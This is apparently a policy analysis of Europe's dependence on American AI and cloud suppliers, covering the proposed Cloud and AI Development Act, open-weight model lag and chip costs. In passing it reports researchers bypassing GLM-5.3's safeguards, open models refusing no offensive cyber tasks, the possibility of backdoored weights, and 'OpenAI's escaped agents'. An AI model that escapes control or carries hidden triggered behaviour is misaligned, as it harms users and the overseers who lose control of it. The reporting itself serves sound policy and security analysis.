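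Suppose a bakery in Gothenburg pays Lovable for an app that takes cake orders. Lovable passes the owner's description to a model made by Anthropic or Google, which writes the code (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026, *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*). Part of the bakery's subscription therefore pays for tokens and part for cloud services. On 4 June, Lovable announced a deal that should increase its use of Google Cloud fivefold. The deal also gives it wider access to Google's Gemini models and to Claude.

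Google can earn money from the bakery in several ways. It sells cloud services and models to Lovable and owns part of it through its investment arm, CapitalG. Google also owns shares in Anthropic and rents computing capacity to it.

The following figures are illustrative and not Lovable's. They show what happens to $100 of revenue at an application company that spends $45 of it on models.

| Per $100 of revenue | At first | Model prices rise 20% | Model prices halve |
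|---|---|---|---|
| Models | $45 | $54 | $22.50 |
| Cloud hosting and payment fees | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Staff, marketing and other costs | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Profit | $15 | $6 | $37.50 |

If the company keeps its own prices and usage unchanged,

fall in profit margin = (model costs ÷ revenue) × rise in model prices

A 20% rise in model prices takes 9 percentage points off the company's margin, more than half of its profit. A company with Lovable's revenue would lose $54 million a year. A rise of one third would leave no profit. The company could recover the 20% rise by charging its customers 9% more, but some of them would leave. A firm that spends only $5 of every $100 in revenue on models would lose one percentage point from the same 20% rise, so the danger depends mostly on how much of its product a company buys from suppliers.

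### Suppliers that compete, raise prices and own shares

In April 2026, images on X appeared to show an app builder inside Anthropic's chatbot, which would compete with Lovable's entire product. Weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Harvey, Legora and Robin AI, which sell AI tools to lawyers, had all built their products around Claude. Kaltheuner and Saari compare European companies in this position to an outsourced research department. These companies take the risk of finding out which applications people will pay for, and the model developer can then copy the ones that work. The developer also has a cost advantage, because it does not pay the API price for its own tokens.

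So far this has not visibly hurt Lovable. Investors valued it at $13.3 billion in August, twice its previous valuation of $6.6 billion (Dina, 2026, *'Still day zero'*). They evidently do not expect Anthropic to take over its market soon. But a few months of growth in a booming market is weak evidence of what will happen when growth slows and developers look for new revenue.

Developers can also change their prices. Anthropic recently moved from a flat rate to charging by usage, which, according to Kaltheuner and Saari, destabilised companies that had built on its models. Under usage pricing, a company that charges its own customers a fixed monthly fee loses money on the heaviest users. Developers can also change how a model behaves without notice, so that instructions that used to work give worse results.

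Kaltheuner and Saari expect prices to rise because developers are keeping them low to win customers. So far, however, the price of any fixed level of quality has fallen. Nicolas (2026) notes in *The moat is moot* that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost $60 in 2021 and six cents in 2024. But Lovable's customers expect better models than that, and on 22 September the company announced that it had added Claude Opus 5.5, then Anthropic's best model on general sale. Companies that always buy the newest model benefit much less from falling prices.

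Shareholdings also connect these companies. CapitalG led Lovable's funding round in December 2025. Menlo Ventures, which has also invested in Anthropic, led the August round, according to Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026). Kaltheuner and Saari argue that such investors have a reason to direct Lovable's spending towards the models they partly own. They establish a motive but do not show that any investor has acted on it. Lovable had 54 investors in June, and most of them would lose money if it overpaid for models to please one shareholder.

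The more likely effect comes when venture capital funds sell their shares, as they eventually must, because the buyers with the most cash are often the big American suppliers. OpenAI, for example, tried to buy the coding company Windsurf before Google hired away its key people in a deal worth billions.

The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the EU set up to keep companies in Europe as they grow, co-led the August round of Lovable, a European company. Some of that money will pay for American models and cloud services. The investment can still be worthwhile, because European taxpayers will share in the profit if Lovable succeeds, but it does little to reduce dependence on American suppliers.

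### How Parliament came to choose Claude

The European Parliament uses Claude to manage its digital archives. Armangau reports in *Brussels AI ambitions risk fuelling Big Tech dominance, watchdog warns* that the Parliament could choose only among models available through Amazon Web Services, which already held an EU contract.

Public bodies often end up in this position because of ordinary procurement rules. A sizeable new purchase normally requires a tender, which can take many months. Officials can add a service to an existing cloud contract much faster, so they choose from the cloud company's catalogue. Parliament could not consider models that Amazon did not sell, however good or cheap they were.

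Amazon has sold some of Mistral's models since 2024, so a cloud contract of this kind does not necessarily rule out European models. But a Mistral model bought this way would still run in Amazon's cloud, and Amazon would handle the sale. Armangau describes research by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit, which found that nine of twelve leading AI start-ups offered their models on platforms run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Developers use these platforms because their customers already have accounts there, and each model they add gives those customers another reason to keep the cloud contract.

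Parliament could avoid the problem by buying models separately from cloud services, or by requiring its cloud provider to connect to models from elsewhere. Either would take more work at the start, and officials may reasonably have decided that an archive search tool did not justify it. The same choice is much riskier for a system that a ministry cannot do without.

### The case for concentrating on applications

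Some Europeans would accept this dependence and concentrate on making AI useful, and they have a strong economic argument. An application company avoids the cost of training frontier models and can buy whichever model is currently best, paying by the token. Booking.com and Netflix became very profitable without owning the internet's networks. Much of the benefit from AI also goes to the organisations that use it. If software saves nurses an hour a day, a hospital in Porto gains as much whether the model comes from Paris or San Francisco.

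The Commission supports this approach through its Apply AI Strategy, which promotes the use of AI in industry and public services. A report behind the strategy counts more than 4,100 AI start-ups in the EU, together worth €161 billion. Kaltheuner and Saari object that this figure records where companies have their headquarters, not where the money goes. They compare Lovable with Spotify, another Swedish success, which pays most of its revenue to music rights holders and has spent years fighting Apple over fees. Spotify still depends on its suppliers, but the comparison also suggests that a dependent company can do well for a long time.

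Supporters mention several ways in which application companies could protect themselves. These work against different dangers, as the following rough assessment shows.

| Defence | If a supplier launches a competing product | If one supplier raises its prices | If all leading suppliers raise their prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary industrial data | Often strong | Weak | Weak |
| Switching between models | Weak | Strong for routine work | Weak |
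| Open-weight models | Weak | Strong if they are good enough | Strong if they are good enough |
| Loyal customers and long contracts | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Proprietary industrial data is the best defence against competition. A maker of machine tools may have twenty years of records showing how its machines vibrated before they broke. Anthropic cannot find these records on the internet, so it would struggle to build an equally good tool for predicting faults. But the machine maker still has to pay for the model that analyses them. If it sends the records through an API, it also depends on the supplier's promise not to train on them.

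Lovable has no such archive, because it sells a general tool. It does have a record of more than 60 million projects, and it plans to learn from its customers' results which choices lead to successful businesses. That information could become valuable, but a model developer with more users could collect similar information fairly quickly once it had its own app builder.

Switching protects a company mainly against a single supplier. Lovable already sends different parts of a job to different models, and the German start-up Langdock sells software that connects its customers to several. If the company in the example above could move half its work to an equally good model at the old price, a 20% price rise would cost it $4.50 per $100 of revenue instead of $9. But Kaltheuner and Saari point out that a product tuned to one model may perform better than one that has to work with any of them.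 Switching also helps very little if every leading developer faces the same chip shortage and raises prices at the same time.

Open-weight models could limit a general price rise, because a company can run them itself. Lovable already trains some of them further for its own use. The protection they offer depends on how closely they match the best closed models on a given task.

The application strategy is therefore a sensible way for Europe to get richer from AI. It gives European companies some protection against individual suppliers, but much less against the American industry as a whole.

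### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission wants to use public spending to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order against Anthropic, it proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA). The proposal also covers data centres and support for European AI projects, but its most contested part concerns which cloud services public bodies may buy.

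The Commission's reasoning starts from the dominance of the three American hyperscalers in Europe. The US government can demand data that these companies store for Europeans or make them interrupt a service. The companies have launched "sovereign" versions of their services for Europe, but the Commission believes both risks remain.

CADA would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, and a service must also meet the criteria for every level below its own.

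| Level | Main requirements | Who checks | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has an establishment in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there, unless the public body asks otherwise | The provider assesses itself, and a national authority reviews the evidence unless the provider is a small or medium-sized firm | Yes |
| 2 | Staff and technical support are also in the EU, and a foreign owner cannot get at the data or interrupt the service | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Possibly |
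| 3 | No foreign company or state controls the provider, and its staff are EU citizens | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
| 4 | Nobody outside the EU controls the development of the software either, and cybersecurity requirements are higher | An independent auditor, then a national authority | No |

None of the levels covers hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips.

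Level 2 is the hardest to interpret. An American company's subsidiary in Dublin can encrypt data so that its parent cannot read it, and train local staff to keep the service running on their own, but it cannot stop the US government from forbidding the parent to send software updates. Auditors might disagree about whether a plan for moving to other software is sufficient protection. Providers would choose and pay their own auditors, although CADA includes rules to keep auditors independent.

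At level 3, the Commission could make an exception for providers from a recognised foreign country. That country must not have measures that can force a provider to disrupt its service or that hold back the most advanced technology. After the order against Anthropic, the United States seems unlikely to meet these conditions, at least on a plain reading of the text.

Each member state would have to assess its public services within a year of CADA taking effect, and every two years after that. It would identify the activities that help preserve "public order", in areas such as defence, policing, energy and health, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, these assessments would remain a national responsibility. But the Commission would set the method and could impose a different level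 if it found a country's choice inappropriate. All other public bodies would need a service of at least level 1.

### A police contract under the Act

Suppose CADA passes unchanged and Portugal's criminal police want a cloud-based AI assistant that summarises witness statements. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the Belgian law firm Eubelius expects higher levels to apply to law enforcement, among other areas. Portugal judges that a leak could endanger witnesses and disrupt trials, so it chooses level 3. The police receive four bids.

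| Bid | Cloud service | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | American-owned, with data centres in Frankfurt | Claude | Excluded, because the service can reach level 2 at most |
| B | French-owned, but it sends each request to Virginia | Claude | Excluded, because data leaves the EU and an American subcontractor processes it |
| C | French-owned, with everything in France | Mistral Large 4 | Can compete |
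| D | French-owned, with everything in France | A Chinese open-weight model | Can compete if the software passes the security checks |

The police then score the remaining bids. For innovative cloud services and AI systems, CADA would require buyers to give some credit for a bid's contribution to European technology. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. Suppose bid C gets 13 of these 15 points and 80 of the other 105, for a total of 93, while bid D gets 5 and 90, for a total of 95. Bid D wins. Under the proposal, the European criterion must not be "decisive". Any criterion that carries points will decide some close contests, but one worth at most 15 points cannot make a clearly worse bid win.

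The police could still choose bid A in exceptional cases. They would have to show that no adequate service existed at the required level, that a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or that following the rules would cost too much. If Claude caught contradictions between statements and the other models missed them, the police might argue that neither C nor D was adequate.

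*Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) argues that the gap between frontier systems and the next-best ones is widening, so Europe loses more and more by restricting access to the best models. If that is true, strict levels would leave the police with worse tools unless public bodies use these exceptions. But if they use them freely, the levels will change very little. The right balance probably differs between contracts, which is a good reason to test the models on real tasks before the tender.

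If the police were already using an American-owned service, they would have up to 12 months to leave it. The ministry in Lisbon that summarises planning applications would probably need only level 1. It could stay with an American-owned cloud in Frankfurt, or even have the work done in Virginia if it explicitly asked.

### Whether the rules reach AI models

The assurance levels apply to cloud services, not to models. In the police contract, they determined where a model could run and who could operate it, but gave Mistral no advantage over its Chinese competitor. CADA mentions AI systems separately, mainly in the rules on European added value, support for small firms and joint purchasing.

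The levels can still affect models indirectly. Claude is a closed model, so using it requires a service run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners, which levels 3 and 4 would generally exclude. An open-weight model can run on a European provider's machines. CADA would thus favour open-weight models over closed American ones in the most sensitive public services, as a side effect of rules written for the cloud.

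It is less clear whether the levels apply when a public body buys access to a model's API directly. They would if the API counts as a cloud service. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), counts ready-made applications such as office software as cloud services, which suggests that an API could count too.

Another question is whether model weights count as software, because level 4 requires that nobody outside the EU control the software's development. CADA takes its definition from another EU law, which refers to computer code, and a file of weights consists of numbers. If weights count as software, Chinese and American open-weight models could not run in a level 4 service. If they do not, such models could run in Europe's most sensitive systems, even if the developer had trained them to behave badly in certain situations. Parliament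 and the Council could settle both questions with a sentence or two in the definitions.

The joint purchasing rules could help with the problem Parliament had when it chose Claude. They would let the Commission buy AI systems for national authorities, including through a purchasing list that new suppliers can join at any time. Public bodies could then order a model without first choosing a cloud company, and buying together would give them more bargaining power.

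### Too weak or too strict

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce dependence. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, where American hyperscalers can compete much as they do now. Level 2 would allow the hyperscalers' "sovereign" services that the Commission itself considers inadequate. Warso and Irion also fear that the levels would become a maximum, so that a town that wanted a European-controlled service for ordinary work might find it harder to insist on one.

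The Commission agrees that most public services do not need the highest levels, but regards this as proportionate. If the other 30% of activities split evenly between levels 2, 3 and 4, providers under American control would lose access to 20% of all activities, a substantial change for the services affected. The actual split is unknown because 27 governments would decide it, and many might choose level 2 to avoid the cost of moving.

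Warso and Irion recommend dropping the public order condition, so that any public body could require a higher level. They also want contracts with several suppliers to become the default, whereas the proposal only asks governments to consider them. The second idea is better because it would help with price rises, outages and government orders, whatever the supplier's nationality.

Removing the condition could cause legal trouble. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has promised its partners, including the United States, access to many public contracts. The agreement allows exceptions to protect public order, and the Commission relies on them. A rule that kept American companies out of contracts for school timetables would be much harder to defend on that ground.

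American companies already consider the proposal unfair. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the complaint of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large American technology companies. EPRS reports that the critics who call the proposal discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU, while several European organisations support it.

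Levels 3 and 4 treat companies differently depending on who owns them. Two providers with the same equipment, staff and security could get different results if one had an American parent. The June order is a good reason for this distinction in policing or defence, because ownership determined which government could stop the service. Security is a much weaker reason for giving extra points to European hardware or research, and those points are mainly industrial policy.

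The complaint about fragmentation is only partly convincing. Several countries already have or are preparing their own rules for sovereign clouds, and a provider that passed one assessment under CADA could sell at that level across the EU. But national governments could still choose different levels for the same activity, so a cloud service might meet the required level for hospitals in Spain but not in Portugal.

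Many of the European supporters have commercial interests too. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecom operators, welcomes using public demand to create business for European providers, which would include its members. The German industry association Bitkom takes a middle position in *Cloud & AI Development Act*. It supports the proposal but wants levels that match the sensitivity of each use, and openness to trusted partners.

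The proposal had a difficult start even within the Commission. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) was the board's third opinion on the analysis supporting the proposal. It was positive, but the board still asked for improvements.

As of early December 2026, CADA is still before Parliament and the Council. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported in November that members of Parliament wanted more control over essential technologies and help for European companies to grow. According to a law firm's analysis on LexBlog, the assurance levels are likely to be one of the main disputes between the two institutions.

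If the legislative process took two years from the proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would take effect in mid-2028. Governments would finish their first assessments by mid-2029, and some public bodies would not have to leave their current provider until mid-2030. A ministry that wants a tested second supplier can already ask for one in its next contract.

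## Whether open-weight models can replace closed ones

A ministry that wants a second supplier could run an open-weight model on European machines. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one on general tests, which is close enough for most office work, but the lag is longer in cybersecurity. The model also comes from China and needs several servers full of expensive chips.

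### What a download secures

On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the Lisbon ministry downloaded them that day, it could still run the same model in 2036, whatever Moonshot or any government had decided since. As with any open-weight model, it could also keep its planning applications in the building, train the model further and have someone examine the model's internals. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, users of open-weight models pay only for the computing.

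The download does not include the training data, and Moonshot has no duty to publish its next model. The ministry would also still need chips, which wear out and mostly come from Nvidia.

Open weights therefore make the effect of losing a supplier gradual rather than sudden. Fable 5's customers lost their model within hours. If a ministry's supplier of open weights stopped publishing, the ministry could keep using the model it already had, and would fall behind only as other models improved.

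### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which put it 177 days behind.

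This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when the weights of K3.1 Pro came out, and 29 days later it had reached 93.

Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI warns that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

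| What the test covers | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | About 6 months |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best at each time | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
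| Short cybersecurity tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |

### Why one average can mislead

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with four months on the general index. The furniture test is more relevant to an organisation that wants a model to read technical drawings.

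The measured lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. When Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models struggled even with those.

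Changing the tests can change the measured gap between open and closed models. On 23 October, Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its index, 3 fewer than Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 more than GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) quotes the firm's conclusion that the gap between the best open and closed models would shrink from 12 points to 3. Four days later, the firm switched to version 5 of its index, which put K3.1 Pro 12 points behind Opus 5.5, although neither model had changed.

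### What British and American testers found

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out in July. Its cybersecurity results were much worse than a 95-day lag would suggest. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before the weights were public and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

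One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The other is a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to work through.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
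| Tasks ending in the most serious kind of attack, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 completed the full network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the testers established that K3 can complete the attack but not how often it would succeed.

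UK AISI and CAISI had good reasons to call the results preliminary. They switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so ordinary customers would have got much less help. K3's overall cyber score was based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had deliberately built a path through it, and K3 started with access to it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

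K3.1 Pro closed much of this gap within months. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed one of them in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to show which model is better. Neither completed the hardest network, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had. AISI concludes that the lag of four to seven months has broadly held, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

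Less than five months after the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 from foreigners, anyone could download a model that matched it on these tests.

### Chips for one copy, and for a country

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and K3.1 Pro is the same model with further training. The memory needed to hold it is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

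The weights fill 2,800 gigabytes at eight bits each. Storing them at four bits reduces this to 1,400 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The minimum number of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, is the size of the weights divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up.

| Accelerator | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (80 GB) | 35 | 18 |
| Nvidia H200 (141 GB) | 20 | 10 |
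| Nvidia B300 (288 GB) | 10 | 5 |

These numbers are too low in practice, because thirty-five H100s would hold the weights but leave no memory for the text the model is reading. Servers usually contain eight chips, so a sensible minimum at four bits is three H100 servers. At $2 per chip-hour, those 24 chips cost about $420,000 a year. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at four bits it takes up 550 gigabytes and fits in one such server.

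A ministry could run a working copy of K3.1 Pro on three servers, but that would not be enough to serve a country. Suppose Portugal gave the model to 500,000 public employees, and each made 20 requests a day, with 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. That is 50 billion tokens a day. The model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At two operations per parameter, the daily total is about 10²² operations. If all the work fell within eight hours and H100s ran at 10% of their maximum speed, Portugal would need about 1,800 of them. They would cost $32 million a year, or $63 per employee, not including staff, spare servers and software.

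Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, which Willison notes is half the price of Opus 5.5. For the same use over 250 working days, Portugal would pay Moonshot about $45 million and Anthropic about $90 million.

Chatting with documents is therefore affordable for a government the size of Portugal's. AI agents could change that, because they may read and write for hours on a single task. If they raised use a hundredfold, Portugal would need 180,000 chips, about a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A country could reserve its own chips for courts, hospitals and police, and buy the rest of its computing capacity from the cheapest provider. But it has to secure those chips before a crisis, because everyone else who lost access to a closed model would be looking for chips the same week.

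### Relying on Chinese developers

A European government that replaces Claude with Kimi exchanges one foreign supplier for another. Woodward and Rogoyski find that open-weight models are a better hedge than most people assume, but also "more politically exposed".

Licensing is the most ordinary obstacle to replacing closed models with open-weight ones. Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A buyer's lawyers therefore have to read that licence instead of relying on standard open-source terms. Whether a developer can withdraw rights it has already granted depends on the licence's wording, but either way it can attach new conditions to its next model.

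Developers can also stop publishing weights. American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight releases, but Chinese companies now lead them. Between late July and K3.1 Pro's launch in October, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models, as 佘 reports, and some people in China began to ask whether the country's models had permanently fallen behind. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given that reason. The Chinese government could restrict the export of weights, much as the American government restricted access to Fable 5. A developer that can sell a model at a high price also has less reason to give it away.

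American policy also affects these releases. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips without importing them. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

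If Moonshot's models keep arriving two months behind the frontier, the lag just before each new model would reach about eight months with six months between releases, and about fourteen with a year between them. Other developers would fill some of the gaps, but many of them rent chips in the same way. The rule does not seem to affect a ministry in Lisbon that runs Kimi for its own staff, because the ministry would not be supplying computing power to a Chinese company.

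Local hosting removes the most common security worry, that data will reach Beijing, because a file of weights cannot send anything and the ministry controls the software around it. It is harder to rule out that someone has trained the model to write insecure code or slant its answers when a certain phrase appears. The British and American testers measured what K3 could do in an attack but did not look for such hidden behaviour. A ministry can reduce the danger by cutting the model off from the internet and having a different model check its code. Using Ergo instead would avoid a Chinese supplier, and Washington could not take back copies that Europeans had already downloaded, but Ergo is about three months behind K3 in capability. European open-weight models are another possibility.

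### Whether closed providers are losing their advantage

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights have already ended the advantage of closed providers. Most training text comes from the public internet, and the main techniques appear in published papers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 with a model that reportedly cost under $6 million to train. If Grogan is right, spending billions no longer buys a lasting lead, and companies that run and apply models will make the money. Grogan adds that a government should prefer having the weights to having a contract with a supplier, because a supplier can't take the weights away by changing its policy.

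Grogan published the paper in March 2026, and by June its advice to governments looked very good. Its economic argument has held up less well. The $6 million figure leaves out the research that preceded the final run, and Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the quarter the paper appeared. Many customers evidently think a few months' lead is worth paying for.

People have also announced the end of closed models' lead before. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that the French model Mixtral seemed to be closing in on GPT-4 in December 2023, until OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. A year later, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 points to 95.5. Dborin's *Prediction* used Artificial Analysis scores to forecast that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

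Raschka's figures show no clear trend in how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so they do not support the idea that open-weight models are ceasing to compete either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 in 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95, K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. But the difference in ability can grow even if the lag stays constant, because closed models now improve more in three months than they used to. Barczentewicz's claim that the gap is widening could be true in this sense.

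Closed developers may also gain an advantage that is harder to copy by training their models continually on user feedback, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests. A company that publishes weights sees little of what people do with them on their own machines. The same article predicts that open models will spread in repetitive work, where a cheap model that is good enough is a better choice than a brilliant one.

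How much each new generation of models matters depends on whether the task has a fixed standard or a competitor. Once an open-weight model can summarise planning applications accurately, a better model adds very little. A bank defending its software against attackers has to keep up with them, so a model that was excellent in September may not be enough in December. Software companies and drug developers are somewhere in between, since they can lose customers or a patent by being three months behind a rival. Open-weight models can replace closed ones for much of the work in European ministries, schools and hospitals, but they are a poor replacement where Europeans compete with, or defend themselves against, people who have the newest models.

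### Misuse and safeguards

The main objection to open weights is that criminals can download them too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, succeeding between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude as a closed competitor, but testers without that interest found much the same. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

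Z.ai said it protected GLM-5.3 by screening requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only on servers that Z.ai controls. The effects of the training are part of the weights, but AISI points out that users can often undo them easily.

Defenders of openness answer that developers can combine it with safeguards. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. This is better than relying on refusals, because a user cannot prompt a model to use a skill it lacks, though more training might restore the skill. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. AISI thinks that no current method guarantees safety, but that several together could reduce the risk considerably.

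Open models help defenders as well. Hugging Face used them to fight off OpenAI's escaped agents in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, looks back on a wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October and guesses that repairs to the internet have sped up out of public view. That is plausible, but fixes can take time to reach users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

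For a European government, using these models and publishing them are separate decisions. If the Lisbon ministry refused to run Kimi, criminals would still have access to it. But publishing the weights of a new European model would add to the danger if the model was better at hacking than anything already available. Its developer should test for that before publishing the weights and delay the release if necessary.

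Waiting helps only if defenders get the strongest closed models in the meantime. The EU's cybersecurity agency started testing Mythos 5 in September, so it had about two months before everyone could download a model of similar ability.

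## What it would take for Europe to build its own models

A European laboratory could train a respectable large model for tens of millions of euros. Matching the best American models would cost tens of billions a year, and that cost would keep growing. European governments have started several projects between these extremes. Whether these projects are worth the money depends on what Europeans want their own models for.

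### Four reasons to build

*Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, by Cyron and Jitsev, gives four reasons: access, risk assessment, early opportunities and basic research. Both lead research groups at German public research centres, which would probably take part in such a project.

Developers decide with each release whether to publish a model's weights, and their governments can stop them from doing so. Cyron and Jitsev see no evidence that anyone can adapt an older open model to match the next generation. If Europe lost access to that generation, its researchers and companies would have to work without the most advanced AI capabilities.

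The June order against Anthropic makes this danger easy to believe. But a European model would help in such a crisis only if it were better than the open-weight models Europeans had already downloaded. At present it would have to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well ahead of Mistral Large 4. A team that knows how to train models would be more useful than any one model, because downloaded weights become outdated. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and within months it closed much of the gap with American models in cybersecurity. Older open models can therefore improve more than Cyron and Jitsev suggest. Europe could prepare for a loss of access fairly cheaply by keeping a team and some chips ready to continue training the best open weights.

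They argue that building frontier models creates opportunities because whoever builds them can use them first and shape what comes next. OpenAI's mathematical results are an example. Only the leaders get this advantage, though. A European laboratory a year behind would have no head start, so the argument supports leading the field or finding something new, but not building a model just to have one.

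Basic research is a better reason. Scientists have a poor understanding of how abilities emerge during training, and they can study this properly only with the data, code and training record. OLMo allows this at a modest size, but the large open-weight releases leave out the data. A company has little reason to publish everything about a model near the frontier, since its competitors would benefit most. Governments often fund this kind of research because nobody else will pay for it.

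### Whether assessing risks requires building models

Cyron and Jitsev also argue that thorough risk assessment requires people who have built "at least some frontier models themselves". A model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and methods, and nobody can reliably work these out from the weights.

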